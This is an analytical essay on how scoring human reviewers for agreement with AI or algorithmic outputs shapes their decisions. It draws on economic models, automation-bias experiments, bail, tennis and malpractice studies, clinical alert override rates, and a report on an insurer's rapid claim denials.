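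Yin and colleagues propose another solution, which is to seed errors in a small random share of cases and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer seeds errors, however rare the system's own errors are. If the employer seeds errors in 2% of cases and pays a bonus of 5, a reviewer who loses an agreement payment of 1 by overriding still gains 0.02 × (5 − 1) = 0.08 per case from checking, which covers the cost of 0.05. This only works if reviewers can't tell the seeded errors from ordinary cases.

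Effort can also push people toward a model when nobody pays them to agree with it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who earns a reward for a right answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and has to spend effort to solve a case alone. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

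With a reward of 4 for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, and an effort cost of 1 for working without the AI, someone who would be right 85% of the time on their own would still accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Paying reviewers for agreement adds to this existing incentive to accept the AI's answer.

### Per-case scoring and override quotas

An employer can also set a quota, for example by allowing each reviewer at most 20 overrides per 1,000 cases and ignoring the agreement rate of anyone who stays within that limit. NaviHealth's target for total days was somewhat similar, except that case managers could use shorter stays to make up for longer ones.

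Under per-case scoring, the reviewer applies the same threshold to every case and can override as many as pass it. Under a cap, the first 20 overrides carry no penalty, so the reviewer saves them for the cases where the model seems most likely to be wrong. The loss in accuracy can be small. Suppose the reviewer who made 49 overrides was 75% sure about 20 of them and just over 50% sure about the other 29, and that 15 in each group were right. With a cap of 20, they would keep the first group, correcting 15 errors and introducing 5. Accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 96.0%, while agreement would rise from 95.1% to 98%.

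The cap causes harm when the model gets worse. If a software fault raised the error rate from 5% to 15%, a reviewer who still caught 60% of the errors would want to make 90 corrections, but the cap would allow at most 20. A reviewer under per-case scoring could still override every case above the threshold. A cap also requires the reviewer to guess what errors are coming, because an override used early in the month might leave none for a worse error later.

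A minimum quota for overrides creates the opposite problem. If an employer demanded 50 overrides per 1,000 cases from a model with an error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who corrected all 10 errors would have to change 40 correct outputs to meet the quota. Accuracy would fall from the model's 99% to 96%.

Holstein and colleagues tested a milder way to encourage independence, paying people for deciding by themselves. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's suggestion on the screen. A third earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. The second group accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the image in 13% of cases, compared with 50.5% in the first group, but was slightly less accurate, at 63.2% compared with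 64.3%. In 45% of cases they chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of those matches must have been honest, since two correct answers are the same, but participants also wrote that they did it for the bonus.

The last group could earn a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. Their overall accuracy was 65.3%, and their accuracy on images where people usually do better than the AI rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The overall differences are small, and the task was short and low-stakes. Still, the contrast between the two bonuses fits the formulas, because a bonus for independence on every image also rewards it where the AI is better.

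### Related results in economics

Economists studied agreement with a boss long before anyone scored reviewers against software. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor evaluates them subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A supervisor needs to know some quantity but has only a rough estimate of it. The worker can produce a better estimate by working harder. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the supervisor can only pay the worker according to how close the two estimates are.

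Paying a worker for an estimate close to their supervisor's can motivate effort if the worker doesn't know the supervisor's estimate. Suppose the supervisor's estimate has an error variance of 4, and hard work cuts the worker's from 4 to 1. If the errors are independent, hard work reduces the average squared gap between the two estimates from 8 to 5, which raises the worker's pay. But a worker who sees the supervisor's estimate first can copy it and reduce the gap to 0 without working. According to the Overcoming Bias post, a boss who reveals an estimate too early loses all ability to motivate effort this way. A reviewer who sees the model's output alongside the case can likewise copy it.

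Blind review restores some of the incentive to work, but it does not remove the incentive to conform. A reviewer who knows that the model ignores the stairs in a patient's home would score better by ignoring them too. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honest reports. Even if they are right, simple agreement scoring isn't such a contract when the reviewer can see the model's answer. An employer that can get an answer key has no reason to pay reviewers for closeness to the model, because it can pay them for being right.

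Agreement is also only one part of a reviewer's job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies how to pay people for jobs with several tasks. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In one part of the model, any attention a worker gives to one task is taken from the others. The employer can measure one task but not another, and the job is worth nothing if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task. Workers will do some work for a fixed wage and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

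Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if pay must be a fixed sum plus an amount per unit of measured performance, the best amount per unit is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Any positive payment would draw all of the worker's attention to the measured task. A reviewer's log measures agreement but not checking, so the result favors a fixed salary over agreement scoring. The result no longer applies if the employer can also measure checking, for instance with seeded errors. It also depends on the two tasks competing for attention. Rewarding a measured task makes more sense when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier, but a reviewer can accept an output without reading the file.

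Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can encourage a task by removing the rewards for competing ones. In the checking formula with w = 5, for example, cutting the agreement payment from 1 to 0 encourages checking exactly as much as raising the audit rate from 50% to 70%.

An employer may also penalize only the overrides that turn out to be wrong. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who faces an extra penalty for errors made by overriding an algorithm's recommendation, such as a judge who gets into trouble for releasing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing. The judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks, and the judge knows how reliable each source is. Apart from the extra penalty, the judge wants the same decisions as the algorithm's designer.

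In one of their examples, the judge sees one number between 0 and 1 and the algorithm sees another. The numbers are independent, all values are equally likely, and the chance of a bad outcome after release is the average of the two. A needless jailing and a bad release each count as one error. A judge who sees both numbers should release anyone whose chance of a bad outcome is at most 50%, and will still be wrong in 33.3% of cases because outcomes are uncertain.

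With an extra penalty of 2 for a bad release against advice, the judge will override a jail recommendation only if the chance of a bad outcome is at most 25%. That chance is the average of the algorithm's number and the judge's, and the algorithm recommends jail only when its own number is above 0.5, so the average is always above 0.25. The judge therefore never overrides a jail recommendation, although a quarter of them should be overridden, and the error rate rises to 35.4%. If needless jailings against advice also carry the same extra penalty, the judge follows every recommendation, and the error rate is 37.5%, the same as if the algorithm decided alone.

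McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a given recommendation rule, a larger extra penalty never makes the judge follow the algorithm less and never improves the decisions. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. Their penalty is milder than an agreement payment, because a judge who is certain that the algorithm is wrong expects no extra penalty for overriding it. With the agreement payment and rare audits, even a reviewer who is certain that the model is wrong accepts its recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If the judge faces no extra penalty in those cases, a well-chosen rule of this kind produces decisions at least as good as those of the judge or the algorithm alone.

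### When agreement scoring improves decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess assume a judge who knows how much weight the algorithm deserves. Without that assumption, pressure to agree can help. Removing all of a reviewer's overrides raises accuracy if the overrides do more harm than good:

e·d < (1 − e)·f

A good reviewer can end up in this position just because the model improves. Suppose the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs keeps both rates while the model's error rate falls to 1%. In 1,000 cases the reviewer now corrects 6 errors and introduces about 20, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.6%. Review helps only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, which is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. This reviewer's ratio is 30, so their overrides help only when the model is wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases.

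The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If the model's errors do k times as much harm as the reviewer's, the left side becomes k·e·d. With a model error rate of 1%, this reviewer would still be worth having if k were above 3.3. That might be the case when the model's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's mistakes lead to extra scans.

If agreement scoring removed every override, accuracy would be 1 − e, which the employer could get without paying a reviewer. To do better than the model alone, the scoring has to remove bad overrides and leave good ones. It might do this with overconfident reviewers, whom some researchers have found among judges using pretrial risk scores. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides it in 60. The reviewer is more than 90% sure of 30 overrides and right about 24 of them. They are between 60% and 90% sure of the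 other 30 but right about only 10. Together the overrides already raise accuracy from 95% to 95.8%. With a = 1, w = 5 and audits of a quarter of the cases, the threshold is 90%, so the reviewer drops the second group, which was wrong more often than right, and accuracy rises further to 96.8%.

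## How reviewers respond to evaluation, blame and liability

The calculations above assume that reviewers respond to what their employer rewards. Evidence on whether they do comes from experiments and from natural experiments, in which a rule change lets researchers compare similar cases. But fear of a bad rating is only one reason people accept a model's errors, and the other reasons can look the same in the data.

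### Three reasons for accepting an error

Suppose a model is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. Three reviewers each correct 10 of those errors and change nothing else, so all three have an agreement rate of 99% and a catch rate of 25%.

One of them studied every file, but the files contained no sign of the other 30 errors, so accepting those outputs was justified trust in a model that is right 96% of the time. Another was inattentive, skimming the files and missing 20 more errors they could have spotted. The last reviewer spotted those 20 errors but accepted the outputs anyway because they feared the consequences of disagreeing.

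The log doesn't distinguish these reviewers, and neither does an answer key, because their catch rates are equal. They differ in what they believed when they accepted the errors. Dropping an agreement score would help the fearful reviewer but not the one who lacked the information.

### Inattention and accountability

People can follow a computer's wrong instructions even when they know they have better information in front of them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

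The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those 6 on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.9 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Attention was probably at least part of the problem, since the moving target kept them busy. They also responded correctly to more events overall than the students without an aid, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so the aid was worth having despite the errors it introduced.

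In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for response time or for the tracking task did not have this effect. Agreement scoring also holds people accountable for something other than accuracy, so an employer shouldn't rely on it to keep reviewers alert.

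The evidence that accountability works on professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with trained pilots in airline-type cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable.

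Paying for accuracy doesn't always help either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters were correct 68.9% of the time with an accuracy bonus and 67.3% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. When raters had AI assistance, the bonus did not significantly raise their accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on the AI. Earlier research found that larger rewards did reduce over-reliance. The results may differ because a bonus helps people who aren't trying, but not people who are trying and can't tell when the AI is wrong.

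### Trust and persuasive explanations

Agreement can also rise because a model's advice is useful, or because it sounds useful. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, researchers from Harvard Business School and other universities (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real entries to a health competition. Some decisions had no AI input. For others, the language model GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting the entry, either with or without written reasons.

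Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI input. Written reasons made no difference when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, which a screener could check against the entry. When the AI's grounds were subjective, screeners followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. Experts responded much like non-experts.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When a recommendation was to reject on objective grounds, screeners who clicked on it more were more likely to override it. Closer reading may have led them to disagree, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for supporting evidence.

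A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI input were 19% more likely to match the AI's recommendations, and they made better decisions than people working alone. Adding reasons to the recommendations increased compliance but did not improve the decisions further. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the trade journalist Wright (2026) reports a less favorable result from a newer version. There, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

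The researchers judged decisions against the panel's opinion, so "better" here means closer to the panel, which may have been wrong about which entries would succeed. Agreement rose even though the researchers changed only what screeners saw, not how they were evaluated. When the AI gave only recommendations, some of that increase was justified trust, because decisions also improved. When it added reasons, agreement rose further but decisions did not. An employer who introduced agreement scoring in the same month as a model that gives more reasons could not tell from the agreement rate which had changed reviewers' behavior.

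### Blame for a visible mistake

Kentucky's bail decisions offer a way to study the downside of disagreeing with a model separately from the information the model provides. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could mention whether an algorithm rated the risk of rearrest or a missed court date as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not change how the algorithm calculated risk, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

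Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, in the cases that now came with a recommendation, compared with the high-risk cases. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", and still did so in about half of these cases.

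Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, which fell at 14 points on a 24-point scale. Those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision before the law and 12.7 percentage points more likely after it. Judges were lenient in only 16% of the cases that scored 14, so the extra 6.2 percentage points amount to an increase of about 40%.

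But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how common this was by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterward, which suggests that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40%. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported 40%.

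The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so a judge who knew the level learned nothing more about the defendant from it. If judges had cared only about information, their decisions should have stayed the same. Albright proposes that the recommendation protected them from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge is lenient and the defendant commits another crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved. After the law, a lenient judge could point to the legislature's recommendation if the defendant reoffended.

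Albright tested this on misdemeanor cases in which the defendant had no risk factors. Judges had little need for an algorithm to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are stronger evidence against the information explanation than for the blame explanation. Albright did not observe what judges feared. Some may have followed the recommendation because they thought a legislature had the right to set bail policy, or because it persuaded them. Having to give a reason for departing from it may also have influenced them, even if a few words were enough. The data also cover less than three months before the law took effect. Whatever the mechanism, experienced judges acted differently on the same facts when a recommendation was attached to the prediction.

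It is also unclear whether the decisions improved. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched how lenient the judges already were, but the state chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. Greater agreement therefore brought the judges closer to the state's policy but did not necessarily make them more accurate about risk.

Tennis offers an unusual chance to measure accuracy directly. In 2006 professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. The camera system Hawk-Eye checked each challenged call and publicly overturned it if necessary. Hawk-Eye had also recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before the change, so researchers can count the umpires' mistakes before and after it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) uses 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them.

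Challenges changed the kind of mistakes umpires made more clearly than the number. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. The error rate for all balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, so an evaluation based on total errors would have shown little change.

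The likely reason is that correcting a wrong "out" call is more awkward and more likely to start an argument than correcting a wrong "in" call. After a wrong "in" call, play continues, and a successful challenge usually settles the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Umpires were not just trying to avoid corrections, because they shifted toward wrong "in" calls even though players' challenges overturned 34% of those and only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

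Umpires also adjusted their calls within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were more likely to call later close balls "in". They became more likely to call "out" after it overturned an "in" call, but this shift was smaller.

The tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. A leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls "in", and for the first couple of years Hawk-Eye's data did not count in umpires' formal evaluations. Public embarrassment or a wish to avoid arguments may have been enough to change their calls.

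Umpires make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so they cannot copy it as a reviewer can copy a model. Their behavior still shows that people respond to the consequences of each particular kind of mistake. NaviHealth's target penalized case managers for stays that were longer than predicted but not for shorter ones. If case managers respond as umpires did, more of their errors will probably be stays that end too soon, even if the total number of errors hardly changes.

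### Liability for disagreeing with an AI

Doctors who disagree with a model can also lose a lawsuit over it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might see such disagreements in a study published in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who were being sued after missing an abnormality, one in a stroke patient's brain, where there was bleeding, and another in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rates.

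In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. Compared with having no AI, disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist's case much more than agreeing with a mistaken one helped it.

Participants may have been fair, since an AI finding the bleed is evidence that it was visible, and the radiologist dismissed a warning about it. But jurors only hear about overrides that turned out badly. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a hundred false alarms is not sued over any of them, and a lawsuit over the one real bleed would give a jury little reason to consider those correct dismissals.

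When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third in the case that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. Bernstein said that knowing about AI's mistakes also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

The order of work may also affect blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case where the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist called it normal. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than the one who read it only after the AI had flagged it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

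Jurors do not always prefer a doctor who follows an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

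When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 Americans gave doctors who accepted it an average of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to separate. The pattern was similar among 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Tobia and colleagues had found the same thing among Americans in 2020, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

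A doctor who rejects standard advice from an AI departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the lower rating doesn't come from disagreeing with the AI alone. When the AI and normal practice conflict, a doctor seems to have no clear legal reason to prefer either. But the test could only rule out medium or larger differences, and a small penalty for overriding an AI could still matter to someone who does it every week.

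All these participants judged imaginary cases, mostly alone and online. The studies estimate how much blame a doctor might face for disagreeing with an AI, but they did not observe whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it. If they do, liability would push radiologists to accept an AI's positive findings but give them little reason to accept its negative ones. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may cause an unnecessary scan, while one who wrongly dismisses a real finding may be sued.

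### When an evaluator can see who agrees

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to be scored on their agreement with a model. The closest experiment made people's agreement visible to an evaluator, and they responded by agreeing less.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog, one of the tennis researchers, hired 450 US freelancers to categorize images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's feedback would help decide which 30% of the workers got another job at double the pay. In the control group, the evaluator saw only the worker's final accuracy. In another group, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the evaluator had been instructed to pick whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with AI help.

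Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Reassuring a third group that the evaluator already knew about their strong work history did not help.

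Workers mainly feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. This fear had some basis. When Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers, with pay that depended only on accuracy, these raters marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County worried about the opposite, that managers would accuse them of not using the tool. Both groups knew or suspected that someone was watching how often they followed a model, and both seem to have moved toward what they thought that person wanted. An employer that displays agreement rates without explaining their purpose might get more agreement or less, depending on what its staff assume, whereas staff who are scored on agreement know that their employer wants it.

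Agreement scoring therefore probably raises agreement. Pay can change how often people follow an AI, since participants whom Holstein and colleagues paid extra for solving images themselves accepted the AI's suggestions far less often. Experienced judges in Kentucky moved toward a recommendation without any bonus. It is much harder to say how much agreement scoring would change a reviewer's decisions, because none of these studies tested it and most used short tasks with little at stake.

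It is also uncertain whether reviewers would drop only their bad overrides, and existing experiments give little reason to expect it. Almog's workers followed the AI less often when others could see them do so, but they didn't get better at choosing when to follow it. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus for working alone cut acceptance of the AI's suggestions from 73% to 30% on images where the AI was usually better, but only from 22% to 15% on images where people were usually better. Both experiments pushed people away from the AI, so pressure to agree with it might work differently. A nurse who is certain that a patient can't climb stairs may also be less willing to give up an override than a freelancer who is guessing about a blurry picture.

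To find out, an employer or researcher could randomly assign some reviewers to agreement scoring and others to a fixed salary, and give both groups cases with known answers. Each reviewer would also record a confidential, unscored opinion. If fear of disagreeing were the main problem, the scored reviewers would privately identify errors they officially accepted. If scoring had made them stop reading the files, their private opinions would be wrong too.

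## Override rates in clinical decision support and insurance review

Hospitals and insurers already have records of how reviewers respond to software in millions of real cases. Doctors override most of the drug-safety warnings they see, while doctors at the insurer Cigna signed hundreds of thousands of software-generated denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each. A high override rate can come from habit instead of independent judgment, and a low rate can come from an excellent model instead of careless review, so interpreting either rate requires knowing how often the software was right.

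### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the hospital's software can check the order against the patient's allergies and other medicines and show an alert. A doctor who keeps the order anyway has overridden the alert. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives the same range for alerts about drug interactions, though it credits a different study, and puts the median at 87%. The rates haven't fallen with time. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) cites early studies with rates of 88%, 95% and 58% and recent ones with 91%, 94% and 96%. At the hospital it examined, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

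Doctors are right to override many alerts. The 2025 review describes an academic medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted more of them. Other alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompts physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appears if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, so an override may only mean that the physician opened the list early.

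*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that high override rates have raised doubts about the alerts as well as about patient safety. One way to settle the matter is to have experts judge individual overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013) did this for primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there overrode about 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in three years. Experts reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and considered 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, damage to the heart, or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

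So even the heaviest overriders were right about two-thirds of the time, but doctors who never read an alert could be right more often. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are important. Doctors at the first read every alert and override the 900 unimportant ones. Doctors at the second override 900 without reading them, and on average dismiss 90 of the important alerts. Both override rates are 90%. Experts who sampled overrides at the second hospital would still approve about 90% of them, because most of the alerts were unimportant. They would discover the problem only if they also sampled the accepted alerts and found that these were no more likely to be important than the dismissed ones.

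Real doctors probably fall between these extremes, and bad alerts can push them toward the careless one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss true alerts that could have prevented harm. Two Saudi hospitals seem to have had the conditions for this. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, their software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. When researchers assessed 307 alerts for appropriateness, drug allergy warnings were the ones doctors had most often been wrong to override.

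The design of an alert also affects how often doctors override it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one specialist hospital's system stopped the prescription in 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders, or about a third of alerts overall. The hospital could raise or lower the overall rate by moving alerts between these three levels, even if its doctors' judgment stayed the same.

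Override rates also vary with the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted it 63% of the time overall, 96% in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before, and about 4% of the rest. Some doctors who overrode the alert may have known that the patient tolerated the drug well, and others may have been renewing a prescription out of routine.

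### What the log counts as an override

Software often records a doctor as overriding an alert when the doctor hasn't decided yet. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The software logged 59.6% as overrides. But in 650 of those 742 overrides, the doctor had chosen a sensible step to take before starting a drug: "will repeat the blood pressure measurement," "will review chart," or "will discuss with patient."

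If the researchers had treated those answers as undecided, the override rate would have been 7.4%. If they had also counted doctors who asked for a reminder at the next visit as overriding the alert, it would have been 74.3%. Finding the true rate would require checking later records to see whether each doctor repeated the measurement and then prescribed the drug. An employer that scored doctors on the first click would penalize those who wanted a second reading.

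Logs of this kind also leave out cases where the software raises no alert. If a doctor orders a dangerous drug combination and no alert appears, there is nothing to override, so the override rate doesn't include the case, even though the doctor missed the problem and the software failed to flag it.

### Wrong AI suggestions on medical scans

Doctors who dismiss nine drug alerts in ten can still defer heavily to software when they read scans. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had written but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next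 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and changed about 20% of the right ones, so their d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells errors from correct outputs, was about zero. Very experienced radiologists had a d′ of about 0.8.

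These figures also partly support the case for agreement. A reader who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. The rates in the table imply accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced readers and 71% for very experienced readers. Most of these radiologists followed the supposed AI too often when it was wrong, yet the less experienced ones would have done better by always following it. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, even the very experienced readers would have been right just 79% of the time, compared with 90% for a reader who accepted every suggestion.

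However, this calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad. Two neighboring categories both mean that nothing suspicious is present, and confusing them does far less harm than missing a cancer. A reader could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category, so the catch rate understates how often readers disagreed. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, so a hospital can't use the results to predict how its own radiologists would do with a real product.

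In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings under each condition, so the stable result among the most experienced may not appear in a larger study. In practice, they would also have a legal reason to accept a false alarm, since mock jurors harshly judged radiologists who had dismissed a correct AI finding.

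Radiologists who change a rating to match the AI's aren't always showing automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI.

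### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) review system shows how little a reviewer's agreement can mean. After a patient has had a test or treatment, an algorithm checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the list of those for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors to be denied. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds.

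In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from 2022 showing that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing the patients' records.

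Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment.

ProPublica's report doesn't give an override rate, and one would add little. If the reporting is correct, the oversight was nominal, because a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctor's signature is therefore not evidence that the denial was right or wrong. The list may have been accurate for most claims, but nobody could tell from the doctors' agreement with it.

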